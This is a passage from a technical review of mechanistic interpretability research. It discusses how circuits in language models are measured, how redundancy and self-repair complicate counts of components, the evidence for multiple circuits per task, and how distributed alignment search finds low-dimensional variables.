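Li and Subramani measured how often the same components recur across examples in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colors, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each model and task, they built a consensus set as in their comparison of neurons and features, from the top 10% of units on each of 1,000 examples, ranked by averaged gradients. They then calculated reuse, the share of each example's circuit that belonged to the consensus set, and averaged it over the examples.

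They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks and once with MLP neurons, then repeated both analyses with RelP scores. To test whether a consensus set was specific to its task, they compared the accuracy lost from ablating it with the accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' sets.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, averaged gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
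| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own set, averaged gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own set, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but they matter about as much for other tasks. The neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur.

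Reuse of heads and MLP blocks is high partly because there are so few MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and they filled an average of 20 to 24 of the 24 places in each example's circuit when Li and Subramani used averaged gradients. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the task. In Gemma 2, the consensus sets for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, although the tasks are largely unrelated. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

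The scoring method also affects which components are in the consensus set. For heads and MLP blocks, the sets that averaged gradients and RelP produced for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, by the same measure Méloux and colleagues used. Sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from averaged gradients.

Neuron reuse of 3.9% is low but well above chance. If each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The recurring neurons are also important. On average, ablating them removed an additional 49% of the models' normal accuracy compared with ablating a random set of the same size.

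IOI was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's consensus set for IOI, the model still got every sentence right. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each sentence separately, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. The second ablation also removed several times as many features, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the consensus set omits features that the model needs to choose the name.

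### The size of each circuit was chosen in advance

These results don't show how many components one example needs, because Li and Subramani set the size of each circuit in advance at 10% of the model's neurons, or about 24,000 per example in Gemma 2 2B. They didn't test whether a smaller set would reproduce the answer.

The fixed size also makes low reuse hard to interpret. Suppose the model uses the same 200 neurons on every example, and the other 23,800 in each circuit are included only because their scores are noisy. Reuse would then be below 1%, even though the mechanism never changes. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement, so this is plausible.

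Smaller circuits should contain less of this padding. When each example's circuit included only the top 1% of neurons, or about 2,400, the consensus sets in Gemma 2 2B had between 37 and 763 neurons. They could cover at most 32% of a circuit for the color questions and 15% for any other task. Reuse therefore remains low, but a circuit of 2,400 neurons would still be mostly padding if the model used only 200.

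The consensus set varies widely in size. At the 10% setting, it had about 170 neurons for the hard science questions in Gemma 2 2B and almost 6,900 for the color questions. The average was 2,242 neurons, compared with 226 when the units were SAE features. These figures count components that recur, so they don't measure how many components one example needs or how many the whole task uses.

We can work out a minimum size for the union. Reuse in Gemma 2 2B averaged 9.4% across the six tasks, so about 21,700 neurons in a typical example's circuit lay outside the consensus set. Each neuron outside that set appears in fewer than half of the circuits, so there must be more than 43,000 such neurons in total. The union is therefore at least 10 times as large as the average consensus set and nearly twice as large as one example's circuit. It could be much larger, but many of its neurons may be there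 only because each circuit had to contain 24,000 neurons.

Larger feature dictionaries didn't make circuits more consistent. When Li and Subramani used SAEs with four times as many features, reuse stayed the same for IOI and the color questions and fell slightly for addition. More training may make circuits less consistent. In OLMo-2-1B, heads and MLP blocks that appeared in at least 95% of the examples made up 44% to 67% of each circuit early in training. For the rest of the main training stage, they made up 0% to 26%, depending on the task.

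### Families of prompts

Some methods instead trace the circuit for one prompt until a stopping rule is met, so the circuit's size can vary. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by asking why each attention head attends where it does.

A head combines the residual streams at two tokens to calculate how strongly one should attend to the other. Franco and colleagues split each stream into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution along the directions that the head can read. They remove the most influential pieces one at a time until the attention between the two tokens falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process on the heads that supplied them.

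In GPT-2 small, the average circuit for one IOI sentence had 85 nodes and 154 edges. The greater-than task took 45 nodes and 81 edges, and a task about choosing "he" or "she" took 27 nodes and 28 edges. The count also depends heavily on the method. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, an earlier version of the method found 7,086 edges per prompt, while the new version found 215.

The stopping rule only requires that removing the chosen pieces breaks the head's attention, so these circuits are not sufficient sets. If a head attends to a token only when two signals add up, removing either one breaks the attention, and the circuit may omit the other. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block's output. The 85 nodes therefore can't be compared directly with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found.

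Franco and colleagues then compared the circuits for many IOI sentences with two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second. In the similarly small Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which depended on the wording. So a single IOI circuit for either model would combine several different circuits.

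The two groups in GPT-2 small use many of the same components in different ways. One head that copies the correct name to the output appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, this mark can't identify it, so the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs (2024)* had reported subtle differences between the feature circuits for the two name orders.

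This may help to explain why heads recur across examples and smaller units don't. The same head can do the same job in response to different signals, so the number of signals grows as examples are added while the number of heads stays constant. Likewise, in a multilingual model, IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared components but often used different signals. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

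The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups. One language model wrote the descriptions, and another judged whether they fit. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions fit their signal's strongest examples reliably better than they fit random text, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

### Attribution graphs

The most detailed accounts of how a model handles a single prompt are the attribution graphs that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced a model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike features in an ordinary transcoder, each of its features can contribute to the output of every later block as well as its own. A computation the model repeats over several layers can therefore appear as a single feature.

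The transcoder alone is not accurate enough to stand in for the model. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The corrected version matches the original model exactly on that prompt.

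Each node in the graph is an active feature at one token position, an input token, an error, or a possible output. An edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output by adding up its effects along every path, then keep the most influential nodes. Their default settings reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

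They measure what remains with a completeness score, which is unrelated to the ablation test of the same name. It is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph, and not from errors or pruned nodes. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, four levels of pruning gave these results:

| Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 27 |
| 0.70 (default) | 55 |
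| 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.87 | 236 |

Going from 0.58 to 0.87 takes almost nine times as many nodes, so restricting the account to one prompt doesn't remove the long tail. Some of the extra nodes may be near-duplicates, because features are often more specific than the explanation requires. In a similar acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, though only its first letter mattered.

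Even an unpruned graph is incomplete. For one example prompt, the unpruned graph had a completeness score of 0.80, and only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input tokens. The rest came from errors, which have no inputs in the graph. The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues discuss in the text are smaller still, because the researchers grouped similar features by hand and left out ones that seemed uninteresting, such as features indicating that a prompt is a math problem. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain.

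The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this makes the graphs "essentially useless", and that they focused on case studies where attention was not the main issue. Their interventions generally confirmed the mechanisms in those cases, but we can't infer from this how often a graph would help with an arbitrary prompt.

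Later work has addressed parts of the problem separately. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the model's own neurons, which avoids the transcoder's errors. Other researchers have trained replacements for attention layers, according to Franco and colleagues, whose own method explains attention without one. That method stops at MLP blocks, where attribution graphs provide the most detail. A full account of one prompt would have to cover both attention and MLP blocks, and would presumably be larger than an account of either.

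### Combining the accounts of single prompts

Merging the circuits for many prompts gives a list of components but doesn't explain the task. In the earlier example, the merged list has 304 components, but it doesn't show which six of the 300 variable ones the model will use on a new sentence.

Counting components across a whole task also requires recognizing the same component from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. If 12 features all promote "during", a union counts 12 components where a reader needs only one. Researchers could group features by their role, but Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that worked well enough for all their cases. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe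 prompting*, proposes running related prompts and grouping features by how they respond.

Connections between components also have to hold across prompts. Part of each edge in an attribution graph depends only on the transcoder's weights, so in principle researchers can study it without choosing a prompt. But many of the strongest weights connect features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task helps. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for an answer that ends in 5.

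In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these addition problems. With that model's largest transcoder, an average token activates only 88 features, so a single short problem would involve far fewer features than the whole task. The comparison is rough because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

An account of the whole task also needs a rule for when the model uses which components. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the rule might choose between two procedures based on the order of the names. For addition, it might select the relevant features based on the digits and size of the operands. If the rule is short, the whole task can have a short explanation even when the union of components used across examples is large. If each new wording requires another procedure, as the results for Pythia-160M suggest it might, the account will keep growing as researchers add prompts.

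Researchers could test such a rule by using it to predict the circuit for a new prompt, ablating everything else, and checking whether the model still gives its usual answer. Nikankin and colleagues instead ablated the neurons their rules selected for each arithmetic problem, and accuracy fell sharply. That shows the selected neurons matter, but keeping only those neurons would better test whether the rules account for the whole behavior.

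## Is the smallest set that suffices also necessary, and is it the only one?

Even when a circuit is faithful, the model may not depend on it, and another circuit may produce the same behavior. The table shows how the counts differ for a toy model with two or three components.

| The answer is right if | Smallest sufficient set | Necessary components | Components in a complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
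| A and B both work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A or B works | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| any two of A, B and C work | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In the first case, all three counts agree. In the second, A and B are each a perfectly faithful circuit alone, but ablating either one from the intact model changes nothing. A search for the smallest circuit therefore finds one component, while a search for necessary components finds none. Someone who wanted to disable the behavior would have to know about both A and B.

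Redundancy also multiplies the number of possible circuits. Suppose a model carries out a five-step procedure and has two interchangeable components for each step. The smallest circuit then has 5 components, and there are 2⁵ = 32 circuits of that size, all drawn from the same 10 components. Some pairs share no components.

### Two tests of completeness

For Wang and colleagues, a circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task. As Hanna and colleagues describe their test, it compares the circuit with the full model while both are missing the same components. For any set K of components in the circuit, the two should perform about equally well:

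score of the circuit without K ≈ score of the full model without K

When either A or B is enough, the circuit {A} fails this test, but {A, B} passes. Ablating A leaves the first circuit empty, while the full model still succeeds through B.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample of them. Hanna and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute and that it is unclear how to choose sensible ablations. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit did better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but still failed the hardest tests.

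A cheaper test ablates the whole circuit once and measures the damage. *Slaying the Hydra* calls the result "kill":

removal effect = (full model score − score without the circuit) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

When either A or B is enough, the circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 1 and a removal effect of 0, so this test also detects the omission of B. But it misses the omission of C when any two of the three components are enough. The circuit {A, B} is then faithful, and removing it leaves only C, which can't produce the answer, so {A, B} passes both tests. {A, C} and {B, C} pass too. Ablating random subsets of the components outside the circuit wouldn't help, because {A, B} works with or without C. Wang and colleagues' test does detect the omission, because removing A leaves the circuit with only B, so it fails, while the full model still has B and C and succeeds.

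### Components that compensate

The toy model's components don't affect one another, but in a trained model, ablating one component can change what later ones do.

The IOI circuit has three heads, called name movers, that attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other heads took over the copying. These backup name movers don't normally copy the name, but Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit's 26 heads. The 26 therefore include heads that the intact model doesn't need to produce the answer.

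*The Hydra Effect* found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, the researchers compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

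For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers may also depend on the ablated one. To find out why, the researchers ablated one attention layer, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect again. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit now lowered it less.

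These changes made up for only part of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so the self-repair can't come from that method, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having backups. The change in the MLP blocks suggests another explanation, that they partly erase whatever the attention layers write and have less to erase after an ablation. Normalization could also contribute, since it enlarges what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream.

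Whatever its cause, self-repair makes single-component ablations a poor guide to what the intact model uses, because a component can contribute most of the behavior and still appear unimportant when ablated.

### Ablating components in groups

*Slaying the Hydra* compares this problem to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

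Researchers can do the same in a model by ablating one component while holding later ones at their normal activations, so that the later ones can't compensate. Under ordinary ablation, the name movers in GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the researchers averaged over ablations that held some later heads fixed, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The backups' scores also suggest that they contribute something even in the intact model.

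Trying every combination of heads is impossible, so the paper introduces a search method called JuntaLearner:

1. Give every attention head a number that determines how likely the search is to select it.
2. Draw several groups of heads, ablate each group, and measure the damage to the task.
3. Adjust the numbers to favor groups whose ablation does more damage.
4. Repeat with smaller groups. In GPT-2 small, the group size falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
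5. Rank the heads by how consistently the updates favored them.

Large groups can include both a head and its backup, which reveals their joint effect. Smaller groups then help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness and the removal effect, they measured specificity, the removal effect on the task minus the average removal effect on other tasks. This penalizes circuits made of general-purpose heads that many tasks need. They summarized each measure with a circuit recognition score (CRS):

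CRS = Σ wⱼ · min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

Here h(ℓⱼ) is the measure for a circuit with ℓⱼ components. The weight wⱼ reflects the spacing between sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 head to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. A circuit gets no extra credit if its measure exceeds 1.

The table shows the average CRS over the 15 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution, a recent method, learns a ranking by ablating everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself.

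| Method | Faithfulness | Removal effect | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than ablating one head at a time. The larger advantage in the second row comes partly from choosing the settings with the best scores. JuntaLearner is slower on the two smaller models but much faster on the largest, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head.

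Holding later heads fixed, the idea that motivated the method, lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 it raised specificity but lowered the other two scores. None of the default settings use it. The method's benefit came mainly from starting with large groups. So interactions between heads affect the ranking, but on these tasks they don't make single-head ablation useless.

JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution are nearly equal on faithfulness, but JuntaLearner's default is better on the removal effect in 12 of the 15 cases. The best heads for reproducing a behavior are therefore not always the best ones to ablate to stop it.

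Stopping a behavior can also take fewer components than producing it. In the five-step example, producing the answer takes 5 components, but ablating both copies of any one step breaks the procedure, so a set of 2 has a removal effect of 1. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 10 heads that JuntaLearner identified for IOI eliminated the behavior. This doesn't make the 26-head circuit too large, because a set that disables a mechanism need not contain all of it.

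### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that were as different from one another as possible. They trained an on/off switch for every edge in GPT-2 small and set the edges outside the circuit to zero. The training loss rewarded circuits that solved the task, had few edges, and left the rest of the model unable to solve it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

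For IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every sentence. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. On seven grammar datasets and a task of completing Python documentation, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%. Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and about 20% to 26% on the other tasks.

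Chen and colleagues argue that a task has no single privileged circuit, and that many largely separate ones are active in the model at the same time. They describe the 4.1% overlap between two circuits as close to chance, but random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and these two share 96. The removal test is also hard to reconcile with separate circuits. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model still fails. The second circuit therefore can't take over when the first is removed, either because it depends on some of the 96 shared edges or because the edges outside both circuits interfere with it.

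They also ran the search 20 times and got IOI circuits averaging 929 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share no edges. More importantly, Chen and colleagues found that these 11 edges were over 90% accurate on their own. Most of the other 900 or so edges in each circuit add little accuracy, so low overlap among them is weak evidence that the circuits work differently.

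### Three edges and a head that works backward

Chen and colleagues tested subsets of the 11 edges and found a circuit of three that got 86.7% of IOI sentences right. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. This would be a very compact mechanism if it were how the model found the answer.

The smallest set that suffices almost certainly isn't necessary. The three-edge circuit includes head 7 in layer 10, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues found to work against the correct answer. This head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In the circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. That would explain how the circuit gets the right answer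 by a route the intact model doesn't take.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these edges are dispensable. When they searched separately on sentences where the correct name came first and on sentences where it came second, they found accurate circuits that did not use these edges. Before they separated the sentences, the edges had seemed essential, because removing all three from the IOI circuits they had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a new search that excluded them found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

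However, splitting the data this way makes the task easier. If the correct name always comes first, a circuit can get every sentence right by outputting the first name. It doesn't have to check which name is repeated, so it isn't performing indirect object identification. These circuits may therefore be alternatives for two simpler tasks. There is some basis for the split, since Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two orders, but accuracy on one order can't show that a circuit uses those signals.

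### Why many subsets can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects, and there are so many possible circuits that some must have nearly the same effect.

Suppose there are 40 edges, each of which changes the logit difference on a prompt by between −1 and 1. About 138 billion different circuits can be made from 20 of these edges. The changes from a circuit's 20 edges add up to between −20 and 20, so if we ignore differences smaller than 0.01, there are only about 4,000 possible results. On average, about 34 million circuits give each result.

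But this argument weakens rapidly as we add prompts, because two circuits have to agree on all of them. With four prompts, there are about 256 trillion combinations of results, far more than the number of circuits, so a match is no longer guaranteed. Circuits may still match, since an edge usually has similar effects on similar prompts, but the calculation shows that a varied set of prompts should rule out many accidental matches.

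The general question is identifiability, or whether the available evidence is enough to single out one explanation. According to Chen and colleagues, the closest earlier study is *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025), which examined this question formally for simple models and tasks. In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. The toy model in which any two of three components are enough has eight subsets to check, and three of them tie for the smallest circuit. Further searching can't break the tie, because all three work.

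### Are they different mechanisms?

Two circuits can share few components and still use the same method. In the five-step example, two circuits with no components in common carry out the same procedure.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. Their two IOI circuits overlap by 64% on this measure. But the circuits include 68% and 73% of all heads and blocks, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%. The circuits share many parts, but this doesn't show that they use them in the same way.

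New inputs would be a better test. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes if the sentence mentions "Mary" a second time. If both circuits detect the repeated name the way the model does, both should also make more mistakes on these sentences, while a circuit that simply outputs the first name would not.

The other possible reply is that stricter tests would eliminate most of the alternatives. Hanna and colleagues expect that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but that a circuit that is also complete "should be relatively unique". Chen and colleagues' own comparisons partly support this. In one, they used a different method that also learns which edges to keep. When the circuits only had to solve IOI, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the full model's whole distribution over next tokens, the least similar pair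 overlapped by 34%. On the Python documentation task, the same change raised the overlap from 10.9% to 34.4%.

Chen and colleagues think the stricter target only makes the search keep edges that affect the output in general, whether or not they matter for the task. That may be part of the explanation, but Drori's nonsense task showed that learned switches can produce a behavior the full model doesn't have. A target based only on getting the right answer is therefore too weak to identify the model's own method.

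The ablation method also affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it examined heads within a layer. With zero ablation, the edges that appeared in every run made up 14% of an average circuit. When activations were instead replaced with those from another sentence, the shared edges made up 49%. So stricter or gentler tests can remove much of the variation between circuits, but not all of it. Even at 34% overlap, two circuits of equal size share only about half of their edges.

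### What to report when components are redundant

The size of the smallest sufficient set measures only how few components can produce the behavior with the others ablated. This is useful, but it shouldn't be presented as the number of components the model uses. The number of necessary components is even less suitable, because it can be zero for a behavior that the model performs perfectly.

An account of what the model uses should count the components in the smallest circuit that passes Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Such a circuit is also faithful, because the test includes the case where K is empty, so it can't be smaller than the smallest sufficient set. The difference in size between the two indicates the amount of redundancy. In the five-step example, a study would report 5 components as sufficient and 10 as complete, and add that the 10 fill only 5 roles.

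Combining the circuits from many searches is a poor substitute. The 20 IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found contain 7,382 different edges, about 23% of the graph, and many of those edges may have been included by chance. Researchers also cannot run the completeness test on every subset of a large circuit. They can instead report the smallest sufficient set as a lower figure, then add components until the circuit and the full model respond alike to a stated sample of ablations. That sample should include ablations of whole groups of similar components, because ablating them one at a time can miss backups.

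## Can many components amount to a mechanism of few dimensions?

Even without backups, a simple mechanism can have many components if each supplies a small part of one quantity. Suppose 1,000 neurons each become slightly more active when the subject of a sentence is plural, and a later component responds only to the sum of their activations. Ablating any one neuron weakens the signal a little, so a full count includes all 1,000, even though the later component receives only one number.

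The activations of 1,000 neurons are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, but their sum changes along only one direction in that space. There is no particular reason to expect a transformer to keep a variable in a single neuron or coordinate, because later components read weighted sums of many coordinates. Some researchers therefore count the dimensions, or directions, that carry a variable such as whether the subject is plural.

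### Swapping one direction

Instead of patching a component's whole activation, researchers can patch only the part that lies in a subspace, which is the set of points reachable along a few chosen directions. For a single direction v, a vector of length 1, the formula is:

patched activation = b + (v · s − v · b) v

Here b is the activation on the original input and s is the activation on a second input. The products v · s and v · b measure how far each activation extends along v. For several perpendicular directions, we add one such term for each. The part of b perpendicular to all of them stays the same.

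Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 2 on the original input and 5 and 4 on the second, and later components use only the sum of the two activations.

| Part swapped | Patched activations | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2) | 3 |
| First neuron | (5, 2) | 7 |
| Second neuron | (1, 4) | 5 |
| Both neurons | (5, 4) | 9 |
| Direction of the sum, (1, 1)/√2 | (4, 5) | 9 |
| Direction of the difference, (1, −1)/√2 | (2, 1) | 3 |

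Both neurons change, and swapping either one alone has only part of the effect, so the component count is 2. Swapping the direction of their sum has the full effect and swapping the perpendicular direction has none, so the dimension count is 1.

### Learning the directions

In a real model, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it:

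1. Propose a simple algorithm for the task, with at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions.
3. For a pair of inputs, work out what the algorithm would answer on the first if the variable had its value from the second.
4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that swapping them makes the model give that answer. The model's weights stay fixed.
5. Report the swap accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm agree.

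Geiger and colleagues first tried this on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. It should answer "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the network's first layer, which has 16 neurons, one dimension for each check gave a swap accuracy of 88%, two gave 97%, and eight gave 100%. Assigning each check to whole neurons gave at most 73%. But eight dimensions for each of two checks fill the layer, so the perfect score is not evidence of a compact representation. The scores also come from the same data used to learn the directions.

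In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. Their version learns the number of dimensions as well as the directions. Alpaca had to say "yes" if a price fell between two limits and "no" otherwise, which it got right 85% of the time. They searched 7 of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the price to the end of the prompt, and tested four algorithms the model might be using.

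The best swap accuracy was 90% for a variable recording whether the price was above the lower limit, and 86% for a pair of variables covering both limits. It was only 70% for an algorithm using the midpoint of the range and 72% for one storing the whole range as a single variable. Random directions gave about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the other two.

In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions at a token, or roughly 200 to 400. A yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension, so this is an upper bound, as the size of a circuit is. The directions also worked on new inputs. Directions learned with one price range had a swap accuracy of 95% on another, and those for both limits reached 83% when irrelevant text came before the instructions.

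These checks matter because DAS can find directions that work by chance. In a randomly initialized model of the same size, Wu and colleagues reached a swap accuracy of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. On the new inputs, the accuracy fell to 0%.

### From one dimension to a thousand

The benchmark from Mueller and colleagues scores circuits and also has a track for finding variables like these. DAS did best on that track, while SAE features did no better than neurons. DAS had an advantage because it was trained on the variable itself, so this result doesn't mean that SAE features are useless when nobody has a variable in mind.

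Estimates of how many dimensions a variable needs differ widely across studies from 2026. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studied how a model tracks facts that differ between contexts, such as reality and the scene in a painting. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping two learned dimensions gave nearly full control over which value the model chose, and swapping four gave full control. Directions the researchers constructed by hand had no more effect than the baseline.

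*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a 1,180-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1 70B. When the researchers corrupted the context, the model recovered more of its performance as they patched in more dimensions of the subspace from an intact run. This resembles the long tail in component counts. But they chose the subspace by matching activations across contexts, not by its effect on the output, so it may include many directions that the task doesn't need.

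Two other studies show why a low dimension count should be interpreted carefully. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that information about whether an answer is correct fits in at most five dimensions. But the scores barely change with the number of dimensions. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they were 0.943 with one dimension and 0.935 with 32, where 0.5 is chance. The study also tested whether swaps changed a separate classifier's prediction, not the model's own answer, so they show where correctness can be read but not whether the model uses it. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) sets the number of dimensions to one in advance, so a successful swap shows that one direction can produce an effect, but not that the model represents the variable in only one dimension.

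### Dormant pathways

A swap along a direction v can also succeed when v does not carry the variable the model uses, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains. The swap changes the answer only if the two inputs produce different values along v and later components respond to changes along v. A learned direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

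Their example is a network with three neurons whose activations are (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

If we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works only because it turns variation in the disconnected neuron into activity in the dormant one. Copying both neurons completely from the second run gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so the swap doesn't show that they carry the input to the output.

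In GPT-2 small, the 3,072 neurons in each MLP block pass through an output projection with 768 outputs, so changes to the neurons' activations along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a variable in the IOI task that records whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the neurons of that layer's MLP block, which contributes little to the known IOI circuit.

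| Part swapped | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

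A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. The direction in the MLP block depends mostly on its disconnected part, as in the three-neuron example, but the direction in the residual stream doesn't. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction a faithful representation of the variable.

### Is it an illusion?

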